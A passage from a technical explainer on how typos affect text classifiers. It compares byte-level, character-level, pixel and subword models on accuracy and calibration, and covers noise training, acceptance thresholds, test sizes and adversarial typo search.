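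$$p_t = \frac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \cos(q_{t-1}, k_t)\bigr)$$

Here $q_{t-1}$ and $k_t$ are learned transformations of the two vectors. The probability is 0 if they point in the same direction and 0.5 if they are at right angles. A new chunk begins when the probability is above 0.5. The main network processes the chunks, and a smaller network turns the main network's output into predictions for single bytes.

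Chunks bring back part of the tokenizer's problem, because a typo can move a boundary. In Dang and colleagues' main models, chunks averaged 4.4 to 5.6 bytes, about as long as subword tokens. One H-Net model split the correctly spelled word "checking" after "ch" and put "ecking" in the same chunk as "the". A typo should still do less damage than with a tokenizer, because the model builds each chunk's vector from its letters instead of looking it up in a table.

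A developer can also convert an existing subword model into a byte-level one. *Bolmo* (2025) keeps the weights of the main network and adds smaller networks that turn bytes into chunks and back. The first stage of training teaches the new model to imitate the old one, and the loss reaches its minimum only if the imitation is exact. In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) convert Llama and Qwen models in a similar way and teach them to place boundaries where the old tokenizer would.

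If the byte-level model imitated the original model perfectly on misspelled text, it would make the same mistakes with the same overconfidence. Any improvement on typos has to come from imperfect imitation or from later training on bytes.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, converted Qwen3.8-27B to process single bytes instead of chunks. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, kept all the other weights and continued training on bytes.

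### Accuracy on noisy text

Tao and colleagues found the clearest advantage for a character-level model. They trained CANINE and three subword models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) further in the same way to produce sentence embeddings, then checked how well the similarity of two sentences' embeddings agreed with human ratings. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its score on clean text, while the subword models kept 49% to 55%. With 10% of words missing, all four kept 85% to 90%, so CANINE's advantage is specific to wrong letters.

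These percentages are relative to each model's own clean score, and the paper doesn't give CANINE's. If CANINE's clean score was less than about three quarters of the subword models' average, it would also score lower on noisy text.

Dang and colleagues trained H-Net and Llama 3.2 models from scratch and tested them on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible of four continuations and guessing gives 25% accuracy. The table shows the absolute accuracy, in per cent, of their largest models. The "adaptive" version of H-Net gradually lengthens its chunks during training.

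| Text | Llama 3.2, 1.5B | H-Net, 1.3B | Adaptive H-Net, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 49.0 | 55.0 | 54.9 |
| Extra spaces | 29.7 | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| Deleted characters | 26.6 | 28.2 | 28.7 |
| Random capitals | 25.7 | 26.9 | 28.3 |
| Repeated characters | 26.9 | 29.0 | 29.9 |
| All capitals | 29.6 | 38.8 | 39.7 |
| Average of the five altered versions | 27.7 | 30.8 | 31.6 |

These numbers are hard to reconcile with Dang and colleagues' conclusion that their model "maintains high performance" on text with typos. Deleting characters removed 93% of Llama's advantage over guessing and 88% of the adaptive H-Net's. Over half of the average gap between the two models comes from text in capitals, which contains no typos, and excluding it shrinks the gap from 3.9 points to 2.3. At this level of noise, both models do only slightly better than guessing, so the test is a poor guide to how they would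 perform on a help form where one word in ten has an error.

*Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) has the same problem. Its byte-level model with chunks averaged 29.00% on clean and altered HellaSwag questions, compared with 27.73% for a Transformer and 28.87% for a model without chunks.

Altıntaş and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison. Their 14 models have the same architecture and starting weights and differ only in the tokenizer. The researchers chose simple questions that most of the models could answer, and native speakers of five languages wrote altered versions. The table gives the share of clean accuracy that each model lost. For example, a model that scores 80% on the clean questions and loses 14% of that accuracy would score about 69% on the altered ones.

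| Tokenizer | English spelling and grammar errors | English noise | Noise in other languages | All alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 4% | 14% | 18% | 22% |
| TokenMonster | 8% | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Llama-3.2 | 11% | 15% | 24% | 26% |
| Average of all 14 | 11% | 15% | 21% | 24% |

"Noise" includes typos, scanning errors, missing spaces and characters that look alike. The byte-level model did very well on spelling and grammar errors, but on English noise it was only one point better than the average, which means little with 40 basic questions per language.

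TokenMonster, a subword tokenizer with just 32,000 pieces built from English text alone, lost less accuracy than ByT5 overall. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect it does well because it usually gives a word the same tokens wherever the word appears, while many tokenizers treat "hello" and "hello" with a space in front as different tokens. If so, a more consistent subword vocabulary can provide some of the benefit people expect from bytes, though the TokenMonster model was less accurate on the unaltered questions.

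### When both models train on noise

The comparisons so far are between byte-level or character-level models and subword models that had no noise training. A company that already has a subword model needs to know whether a byte-level or character-level model still has an advantage when both have been trained on typos.

*MANTa* (2022) tested how well T5, ByT5 and its own byte-level model, which learns where to divide the text, handle noisy text. The noise deleted, replaced or inserted bytes at 5%, 10% or 15% of positions. When the noise was only in the test data, the three models performed similarly. When it was also in the fine-tuning data, the two byte-level models adapted to every noise level, while T5 got worse quickly as the noise increased.

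This suggests that the advantage of byte-level models is mainly in learning from noise. That is plausible because one word can have dozens of misspellings, and a subword model may receive different fragments for each one. A byte-level model receives nearly the same letters every time, so what it learns from "mnoth" may help it with "monrh". But the result doesn't fit well with CANINE's large advantage without any noise training, and the two experiments used different models and tasks.

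*Word-Level Representation From Bytes For Language Modeling* (2022) also added noise to the fine-tuning data. Its model, which builds a vector for each word from the word's bytes, beat BERT on every type of noise in a test where models judge whether one sentence follows from another. ByT5 lost even less accuracy when characters were missing. However, ByT5 was trained on a much larger collection of web pages that already contained noisy text, which may partly explain its resistance to typos.

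No comparison controlled everything that matters, as the next table shows.

| Comparison | Kept the same | Different or not reported | Subword model trained on noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANINE and three subword models (Tao and colleagues) | Further training | Original training | No |
| H-Net and Llama 3.2 (Dang and colleagues) | Training text, approximate size | Amount of computation | No |
| 14 tokenizers (Altıntaş and colleagues) | Architecture, starting weights, number of tokens | Amount of text | No |
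| ByT5 and T5 (*MANTa*) | Noise in fine-tuning and test | Original training | Yes |

In the 14-tokenizer study, each model trained on about 100 billion tokens. Because a byte holds less text than a subword token, this was roughly 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and 471 gigabytes for the model with Gemma-2's tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on equal amounts of text to check whether this difference mattered. The amount of text affected accuracy on clean questions but did not explain the differences in robustness.

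On clean text, an H-Net model with 680 million parameters averaged 50.7% over seven tests, compared with 48.5% for a Llama model twice its size. Other matched experiments show no such lead for byte-level models, so the Llama baselines may not have had the best training settings.

### Reading text as a picture

Pixel-based models turn text into an image and read it in small patches. A typo changes a few shapes and leaves the rest of the image almost unchanged. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared one such model, PIXEL, with BERT on text with MulTypo's keyboard errors. Neither model had been trained on noise. At a typo rate of 40%, BERT lost 20.4% of its clean accuracy on film reviews, and PIXEL lost 3.5%.

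But PIXEL is less accurate than BERT on clean text and harder to fine-tune. On clean film reviews it reached 85.9%, compared with 92.3% for BERT. When Tang and colleagues used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ on another task, all ten BERT runs trained successfully and all ten PIXEL runs failed. PIXEL also needs more labels. Going from 2,000 training reviews to 8,000 raised its accuracy by 12 points and BERT's by only 2, so PIXEL would be a poor choice for a company with a few hundred labelled messages.

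### Calibration remains unmeasured

None of these studies reports ECE, Brier score or NLL for answers to noisy questions, and no other published work seems to report them for a byte-level or character-level model. These metrics can't be computed from the CANINE experiment because it compares sentence vectors and produces no probabilities.

The nearest available figure is bits per byte, which Dang and colleagues use to measure how well a model predicts ordinary text. It is the total NLL of a text, in base-2 logarithms, divided by the number of bytes, which makes models with different tokenizers comparable. The adaptive H-Net with 1.3 billion parameters scored 0.760 and the larger Llama model scored 0.800, where lower is better. But these scores measure how well a model predicts the next piece of a clean web page, which is a very different task from choosing a department for a misspelled complaint.

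A byte-level model can be more accurate than a subword model on noisy text and still be just as overconfident, if its average confidence is higher by the same amount.

The architecture could affect confidence in either direction. Rare fragments may make a subword model less confident, and a byte-level model doesn't have these fragments to signal a typo. But fragments can also mislead. If "young" is misspelled as "youneg" and split into "you" and "neg", a subword model might be confidently wrong about the word, while a byte-level model would receive the five letters of "young" and one extra.

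The ideal confidence is normally the same for token-level and byte-level models, because tokens and bytes encode the same text and a program can usually recover the letters from either. For the ambiguous "chaged", it is about 0.8 for either model, and the architecture can only affect how close a trained model gets to that value.

Altıntaş and colleagues have released their models, so someone could measure this fairly easily by fine-tuning the ByT5 and Llama-3.2 versions on the same messages, with and without noise, and recording accuracy and ECE on clean and misspelled text. Comparing the results could separate the effect of the tokenizer from the effect of noise training.

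### Comparing confidence across models

Such an experiment needs a measure of confidence that means the same thing for both models. The per-token average that some studies use for written answers does not. Suppose both models give the answer "sales" a probability of 0.60. If "sales" is a single token for the subword model, its per-token average is 0.60. For the byte-level model the answer has five bytes, and the average (a geometric mean) is

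$$0.60^{1/5} \approx 0.90$$

If answers of this kind are right 60% of the time, the subword model looks perfectly calibrated and the byte-level model looks overconfident by 30 points, even though both models assign the same probability to the same answer.

Longer answers make the distortion worse, as the table shows for a byte-level model.

| Answer | Bytes | Per-byte average when the whole answer has probability 0.60 | Probability of the whole answer when the per-byte average is 0.90 |
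|---|---|---|---|
| sales | 5 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| billing | 7 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| technical support | 17 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

If a company applied its 0.90 acceptance threshold to the average confidence per byte instead of the confidence in a single token, it would accept "technical support" even when the model gave the whole phrase a probability of 0.17.

The remedy is to compare the probabilities of whole answers, including the symbol that marks the end. Without that symbol, the probability of the bytes b-i-l-l would also cover longer answers that begin with them, such as "billing". A subword model avoids some of this overlap because its choice of token also gives some information about where a piece of text ends. *Bolmo* gives this as the reason chunk probabilities are hard to compare between the two kinds of model unless the byte-level model also predicts where its chunks end.

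If the list of departments is fixed, the company can then divide each department's probability by the total for all of them. For example, if the four names have probabilities of 0.54, 0.18, 0.09 and 0.09, the total is 0.90, and the confidence in the top answer is 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60. This calculation works for both token-level and byte-level models.

Two published methods use bytes as a common unit across models, but for other purposes. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) derives next-byte probabilities from a subword model and uses them to train another model with a different tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues divide each answer's log-likelihood by its length in bytes before choosing the best answer. This is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but the result is a per-byte average, which has the defect shown in the table.

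A simpler method is to add a small output layer with one score per department, which works with CANINE and with ByT5's encoder. The softmax then gives four probabilities, and the number of bytes in a department's name doesn't affect them.

### Longer inputs and slower answers

A model that reads every byte handles sequences more than four times as long as one that uses Qwen3.8's tokenizer, which averages 4.35 bytes per token on English. The extra computation hardly matters for a short message like "I was chraged twice this mnoth", which has 30 bytes and six words. It matters for a scanned letter of several pages, partly because the computation needed to compare every position with every other grows with the square of the length.

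*One Byte, One Token* measured the difference in speed on one graphics card. The converted model took as long per step as the original but produced only a third to a fifth as much text in each step. It wrote Chinese at about a quarter of the original speed and took 6.5 times as long to read an input of 64,000 bytes. The slowdown would be greatest for models that reason before answering, because they write the most text.

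Chunks recover some of the speed, but they can make a model worse at handling letters. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained models from scratch on the same 4 billion words and tested them on spelling tasks such as inserting a letter into a word. The table shows some of their 24-layer models, with speed and memory relative to the plain byte-level model.

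| Model | Spelling tasks | Speed when answering | Memory in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer works on bytes | 76.6% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Layers alternate between bytes and words | 69.5% | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| 18 layers work on words, most byte layers come after them | 54.9% | 1.87 | 0.47 |
| Subword model | 39.7% | 3.62 | 0.52 |

The third row most closely resembles the Byte Latent Transformer and Bolmo. In smaller models, Edman and Fraser found that the most important factor was whether the attention layers, where positions exchange information, work on single bytes. The average score on spelling tasks was 2.6% when ten of the twelve layers used word-level attention, and 44.0% when those ten layers used byte-level attention but did the rest of their computation on words.

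These tasks use correctly spelled input, so they don't measure resistance to typos. Recognising "mnoth" as "month" may well depend on comparing letters, and if so, a model that groups bytes into chunks would lose some of the benefit that led the company to choose bytes. But sorting messages doesn't require spelling, and a subword model that can't count the letters in "refund" may still recognise "refnud" as a request for money.

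### Accuracy on clean text, and what is available

A byte-level model can be only slightly worse on clean text. In Edman and Fraser's smaller models, the subword version averaged 42.4% on three general tests and the plain byte-level version 41.2%. Converting a trained subword model to bytes usually loses a little more. After training on about 125 billion bytes, Bao and colleagues' converted models scored on average 2.9 points below the original Llama 3.2 3B and 2.2 below the original Qwen3 4B. They cite earlier conversions to the Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net that lost 7.3 and 3.0 points with more training.

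Converting the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model caused no detectable loss on four of seven tests when it answered without reasoning first, but scores fell by 4 to 6 points on Chinese exam questions and a test of following instructions. Conversion also caused new faults. The model repeated a sequence of eight units in 46% of its answers, and random sampling could produce bytes that don't form a valid character. The repetition matters little if the model only outputs a department name, but it would matter for a product that also writes replies.

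The conversion took about 1,430 hours on H200 graphics processors, plus some 760 hours to generate part of the training data. The developers haven't released the converted model. Bao and colleagues have released theirs, and ByT5 and CANINE are older models that a company can fine-tune. There are still far fewer byte-level and character-level models to choose from than subword models. A company that uses a commercial model through its provider's API can't change the tokenizer.

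### Switching or training on noise

A company that already has a subword model should normally try noise training first, since it is quick for a small model and needs no new labels. Replacing the model means retesting everything, including accuracy for each department and language. The old temperature and acceptance threshold also no longer apply, because they were set for the old model's probabilities.

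There is little evidence that switching helps more than noise training. In Tao and colleagues' experiments with a 10% character noise rate, BERT kept 52% of its clean-text score without noise training and 59% with it, while the character-level model CANINE kept 70% without it. This favours CANINE, but the two results come from separate experiments, and the noise was far heavier than in ordinary typing. Altıntaş and colleagues used lighter English noise and found that the byte-level model had almost no advantage over the average subword model.

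Conversion looks especially unattractive when typos are light. If it lowers accuracy on clean messages by 2.2 points, as it did on average for Qwen3 4B, and one message in five contains a typo, the converted model would have to gain 8.8 points on the misspelled messages to match the original's overall accuracy. Heavy keyboard typos lowered accuracy by at most 4.0 points in the French study, so even a model immune to them would not gain that much.

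For a company that has no model yet, or whose inputs are much dirtier, such as badly scanned letters, a ready-made byte-level or character-level model is worth testing against a subword model of similar size, with noise training for both. *MANTa*'s results suggest that the byte-level model would gain more from that training. The company would have to measure on its own messages whether that model's confidence would also be closer to its accuracy.

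## Testing the model before relying on its confidence

Whether the company trained its model on noisy text, recalibrated it or chose one that reads bytes, it should test the complete system before acting on any answer above the acceptance threshold. The test should include any spelling corrector and temperature, and use labelled messages that the company did not use to build the system.

### What the test should contain

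As in the comparison before training, each test message needs a clean version and at least one misspelled version. To test on real typos, the company can collect misspelled messages from customers and ask a clerk to correct them to make the clean versions.

| Test text | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Clean messages | What the defence costs on ordinary text |
| Each noise type from training, at 5%, 10% and 20% of words | Whether the model learned to handle that type, and up to what rate |
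| A noise type absent from training, such as missing spaces | Whether the defence works beyond the errors it has seen |
| Real misspelled messages | Whether the synthetic errors were close enough to real ones |

The results for each row should stay separate, because an average can hide a large drop in one of them. Brom fine-tuned Laya to tell real Portuguese news articles from fake ones. Typos lowered its accuracy by half a point, but removing the punctuation lowered it by 34.3 points. Fake articles in this collection have more exclamation marks and quotation marks, and the model had relied on those marks.

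The company can leave a noise type out of a trial model's training even if customers really make that error. For example, it can train the trial model without swapped letters, test it on swapped letters, and put them back for the final model. *Unsure but Certain* describes a similar test of a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal values whether the model's answer is right. The researchers fitted the classifier on clean text and swaps. It also worked on keyboard substitutions and insertions, but missing words remained a problem.

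Real typos matter most but are the hardest to find in published tests. All the noise in Brom's audit is synthetic, and he warns that real messages may contain abbreviations, mixed languages and voice transcription errors.

### What to measure

For every row of the table, the company should record accuracy, average confidence, ECE, Brier score, NLL and AUROC. ECE can be low even when confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Unsure but Certain*, for example, one confidence score came from a detector of noisy questions. On noisy maths problems, it had an ECE of only 0.012 but an AUROC of 0.533, where chance is 0.5. The detector presumably gave most noisy problems a similar score, close to the model's overall accuracy on them.

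In the same study, temperature scaling cut the ECE of LLaDA's own confidence from 0.610 to 0.133 but left AUROC at 0.575. If someone had accepted only the more confident half of the answers, 57.5% of the accepted answers would have been wrong, with or without the scaling.

Each figure also needs an interval. The usual method is to draw messages at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the test set, and then recompute the figure. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. When the company compares clean and noisy text, it should draw each message together with its misspelled copy, so that differences in difficulty between messages cancel out.

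Resampling messages does not show how much the results depend on the particular typos, so the company needs to test with several sets of typos. In *Unsure but Certain*, the classifier raised AUROC on maths problems by an average of 0.073 over four sets, but lowered it in one of them. A commercial model's decisions can also vary when the input stays the same. When Brom put the same questions to Jev three times, Jev returned the same decision each time for 99.3% of them, so a few decisions changed without any typo.

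The company should also decide in advance how much accuracy on clean text it is willing to lose, as Brom did with his margin of 2 points. If the interval for the change in accuracy includes a loss larger than that limit, the company can't conclude that the defence is harmless, even if the interval also includes zero.

### How small samples inflate ECE

Small bins inflate ECE because chance gaps in either direction count as miscalibration. If $n$ answers fall evenly into $M$ bins and the true accuracy in each is about $a$, a perfectly calibrated model shows an average ECE of roughly

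$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)M}{n}}$$

With ten bins and an accuracy of 0.8, this gives the following values.

| Test messages | ECE from chance alone |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 3,000 | 0.02 |

Halving the upward bias in expected calibration error (ECE) takes four times as many messages. Delaunay reports ECE with bins of equal width and also with bins that hold equal numbers of answers. Putting equal numbers in each bin avoids nearly empty bins but doesn't remove the bias.

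Comparing ECE on clean and noisy text doesn't remove the error that chance adds either. Suppose a model gives 300 clean messages a confidence near 0.97, so they all fall into one bin. Chance then adds only about 0.01 to ECE. If typos spread the model's confidence evenly over ten bins, chance adds about 0.06. In this extreme case, ECE rises by about 0.05 even though the model is perfectly calibrated on both versions.

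A short simulation shows how much of a measured ECE could be due to chance. The company keeps each answer's confidence and randomly marks the answer right with that probability. It computes ECE on these simulated results and repeats this 1,000 times. If the real ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated values, the model is probably miscalibrated. The resampling intervals described above can't replace this check, because resampling adds more chance variation and tends to push ECE up further.

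### Thresholds chosen on clean text

When confidence is calibrated, a company can set its acceptance threshold from costs alone. Let a wrong automatic decision cost $C_e$ and a clerk's review cost $C_r$. Acting on an answer with confidence $p$ costs $(1-p)C_e$ on average, which is less than a review when

$$p > 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If a mistake is as bad as ten reviews, the threshold is 0.90. On clean Portuguese requests, using this threshold with the released version of Laya led to mistakes and reviews equivalent to 0.99 reviews per request, hardly better than having a person read everything. After temperature scaling, the figure was 0.79.

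The company can also use labelled messages to find the lowest threshold at which enough of the accepted answers are right. This method depends almost entirely on how the model's confidence ranks its answers, so it can work even if the model is miscalibrated. For the same reason, temperature scaling hardly changes which answers the company accepts.

Brom tested counted thresholds on noisy text. He drew 1,000 calibration samples of clean requests and chose a threshold on each sample, aiming for at least 95% accuracy among accepted answers with an allowance for chance. He then applied the thresholds to other requests, both clean and noisy. The noisy requests have the mixture of typos and other errors, with typos in 10% of words. The table shows the share of thresholds that missed the target.

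| Model and language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Missed target, clean | Missed target, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Jev, English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Laya as released, Portuguese | 73.2% | 64.6% | 18% | 98% |
| Laya as released, English | 81.6% | 74.4% | 1% | 18% |
| Laya fine-tuned, Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Laya fine-tuned, English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |

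The thresholds for Jev and the fine-tuned Laya met the target on clean text. Brom then tested them in 12 noisy conditions, covering typos alone and the mixture at several rates in both languages. The fine-tuned Laya failed in 11 of them, with 95% to 100% of its thresholds missing the target. Jev failed in 9, with 13% to 81% of its thresholds missing the target.

The model that did best on clean text had the worst failures because its thresholds accepted nearly every request. That kept accuracy above 95% on clean text but not on noisy text. The released Laya lost more than twice as much accuracy in English, but far fewer of its thresholds failed, presumably because a weaker model needs a stricter threshold from the start.

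Whether an old threshold stays safe depends on its slack, Brom's term for the accuracy among accepted answers minus the target. He measured this most clearly by changing the language instead of the spelling. Jev's English threshold accepted more than 99% of requests at 96.2% accuracy, a slack of 1.2 points. The same threshold met the target in every language where Jev's accuracy was at most 1.1 points lower than in English, and missed it in every language where the loss was 1.2 points or more. It met the target in only 8 of 51 languages, although Jev's ECE never exceeded 0.030 in any of the 51. A low ECE on noisy text is therefore poor evidence that an old threshold is still safe.

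A small loss of accuracy doesn't mean the model's confidence is safe to rely on, either. On news headlines, typos lowered Jev's accuracy by half a point, which Brom could not distinguish from no change. But a fifth of the thresholds aimed at 95% missed their target.

### Why a statistical guarantee fails too

Brom also used Learn then Test, a method with a mathematical guarantee. It starts at the highest threshold and works down. At each step, it computes the probability of getting at least the observed number of right answers if the true accuracy were only 95%. It stops when this probability exceeds 5%. The threshold it selects should then meet the target in at least 95% of calibration samples.

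The guarantee is useful when its assumptions hold. Brom ran 190 evaluations in which the calibration and test data came from the same source. Choosing the lowest threshold with a measured accuracy above the target failed in 147 of them, while Learn then Test failed in none. On typos, however, both Learn then Test and the simpler allowance for chance failed.

The proof assumes that calibration messages and later messages come from the same distribution. It covers the risk that the model did well on the calibration sample by chance, but not a difference between clean and misspelled text, which would remain in a sample of any size. Labeling more clean messages would only make the company more certain about its accuracy on clean messages.

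Even very small differences in the data can make thresholds miss their target. Brom applied thresholds for the fine-tuned Laya to about 3,000 further clean requests from the same dataset, on which its accuracy was 96.5% instead of 97.5%. Learn then Test now missed a 99% target in 30% of the samples.

The company should therefore choose its threshold on messages with a realistic share of typos, and then check the misspelled ones separately, since results can be good overall but bad on those messages. It should also repeat the procedure. In one simulation, Brom made the share of misspelled requests rise and fall every 2,000 requests. Choosing a new threshold for each window of 500 requests left 0.7% of the windows below 95% accuracy, while updating only the estimated accuracy at each confidence level left 51% of them below 95%. Choosing new thresholds required human labels for about a third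 of all requests, but the system had already sent most of those for review.

### How many messages the test needs

Suppose the company fixes its threshold, collects new misspelled messages and finds no errors among the $n$ that the system accepts. If the true accuracy were $\alpha$, this would happen with probability $\alpha^n$. To support an accuracy above $\alpha$ at 95% confidence, the company needs

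$$\alpha^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln \alpha}$$

For 95% accuracy, this means 59 accepted messages with no errors, and for 99% it means 299. Brom's Bayesian rule needs 58 and 298 because its starting assumption counts as one extra right answer. Each error increases the number of messages needed.

| Errors among accepted messages | Needed to support 95% | Needed to support 99% |
|---|---|---|
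| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Planning for the minimum of 59 accepted messages is a bad idea. A system that is right on 97% of accepted messages is good enough to pass a test for 95%, but it has only a 17% chance of getting all 59 right. With about 600 accepted messages, its chance of passing is about 80%.

These numbers apply separately to the accepted messages in each row of the test. If the system accepts 70% of misspelled messages, getting 59 accepted ones takes about 85 misspelled messages. If one customer message in five contains a typo, someone has to read about 425 messages to find those 85. The calculation assumes that the company fixed the threshold beforehand, so the company can't reduce the number of messages by trying several thresholds on the test set and reporting the best one.

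Sometimes more labels don't help, because the text contains too little information. Brom asked Jev and Laya to rate political claims on a six-level scale of truthfulness, and no threshold reached 90% accuracy. When he reduced the scale to two levels, the most confident tenth of the answers were right at least 95% of the time. A company with this problem can ask its model a coarser question or ask the customer for more details.

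### Typos chosen to do damage

Spammers have a reason to search for the typos that do the most damage, so a spam filter needs a separate test on those typos. A help form probably doesn't need this test, because customers have no reason to search for them.

Brom searched for typos that would change Laya's decisions on 200 requests per language. At each step, his program added the single typo that most lowered the probability of Laya's original decision, until the decision changed. The table gives the share of Portuguese decisions that had changed after each number of typos.

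| Typos | Laya fine-tuned | Laya as released |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 69% |
| 2 | 59% | 88% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 96% |

Random typos in 10% of the words had lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy by only 2.9 points. The search gave similar results in English, and Brom did not run it on Jev. The program picks the worst typo at each step without trying every combination, so a more thorough search could find more changes but not fewer.

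Some of the typos look ordinary. When "open temperature" became "open temprature", the model's decision changed from a weather query, with a confidence of 0.9993, to playing music, with a confidence of 0.33. Any sensible threshold would have stopped the second decision. But two typos in a Portuguese request to delete a list made the model decide to brighten the lights, with a confidence of 0.90.

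The decisions that changed had a median original confidence of 0.9999, and in Portuguese 88% of them had started at 0.99 or higher. Raising the acceptance threshold would therefore not have selected the stable decisions.

This is consistent with calibration. A confidence of 0.9999 means that about one in 10,000 such answers is wrong on messages as customers write them. It doesn't measure whether an answer would change if one letter were different. If 27.5% of messages each have one typo, out of 50 possible ones, that would change the decision, and one message in ten contains a random typo, then the damaging typo appears in about one message in 1,800. Real rates of damage are higher, because a sensitive word can have several such typos, but the example shows how almost all of a group of answers can be right even when many of them would change with a single typo.

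To find out whether a particular answer is stable, the company has to change the message and run the model again. Laya takes about 12 milliseconds per request on an ordinary processor, so the company could try 20 random typos on each high-stakes decision and send the message to a clerk if the answer changes. This would catch many fragile answers but would not protect against a determined attacker.

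Brom's paper reports only accuracy for the noise-trained Laya, not results from the threshold test or the typo search. We therefore don't know whether noise training makes thresholds safer or single answers more stable, so a company that trains on noise should run both tests itself.

### Signs of a failed defence

*Unsure but Certain* measures ECE before and after training on character noise, which is rarely done. The researchers trained LLaDA on 200 maths problems with swapped characters. They taught it to copy its own predictions on the clean versions, whereas ordinary noise training uses the correct answers. On noisy test problems, accuracy rose from 37.2% to 40.5% and ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.581. ECE fell by almost as much as accuracy rose, so average confidence must have stayed at about 98%. The model had learned to reproduce its overconfidence on clean text along with its answers.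 AUROC improved from 0.575 to 0.637, but the model was still almost certain of its answers even though most of them were wrong.

The table lists this and other signs that a company may see in its own results.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on noisy text rises, but overconfidence hardly falls | The model memorised its training messages or copied its confidence on clean text | Train on the correct labels, stop earlier, and fit a temperature on new noisy messages |
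| Results are good on synthetic typos and poor on real ones | The generator makes the wrong errors | Count the errors in corrected customer messages and rebuild the generator |
| Accuracy on clean text falls | Too much noise, or typos that turn one word into another | Corrupt fewer messages and reject typos that produce real words |
| The model is underconfident on clean text and overconfident on noisy text | One temperature, or one level of confidence, for both | Fit separate temperatures for clean and misspelled messages |
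| ECE falls, but just as many accepted answers are wrong at the same acceptance rate | The confidences changed and their order did not | Improve accuracy by training or spelling correction, or compare several answers from a reasoning model |
| Accepted answers miss the accuracy target on noisy text | The threshold comes from clean messages | Choose it again on messages with a realistic share of typos, and repeat this regularly |
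| The system accepts almost nothing | Too few labelled messages, or too little information in the text | Label more messages, ask a coarser question or ask the customer for details |
| One apparently harmless change causes a collapse | The model relies on a shortcut such as punctuation | Vary that feature in the training data and test again |
| Results differ widely between sets of random typos | The test is too small | Add messages and average over several sets |
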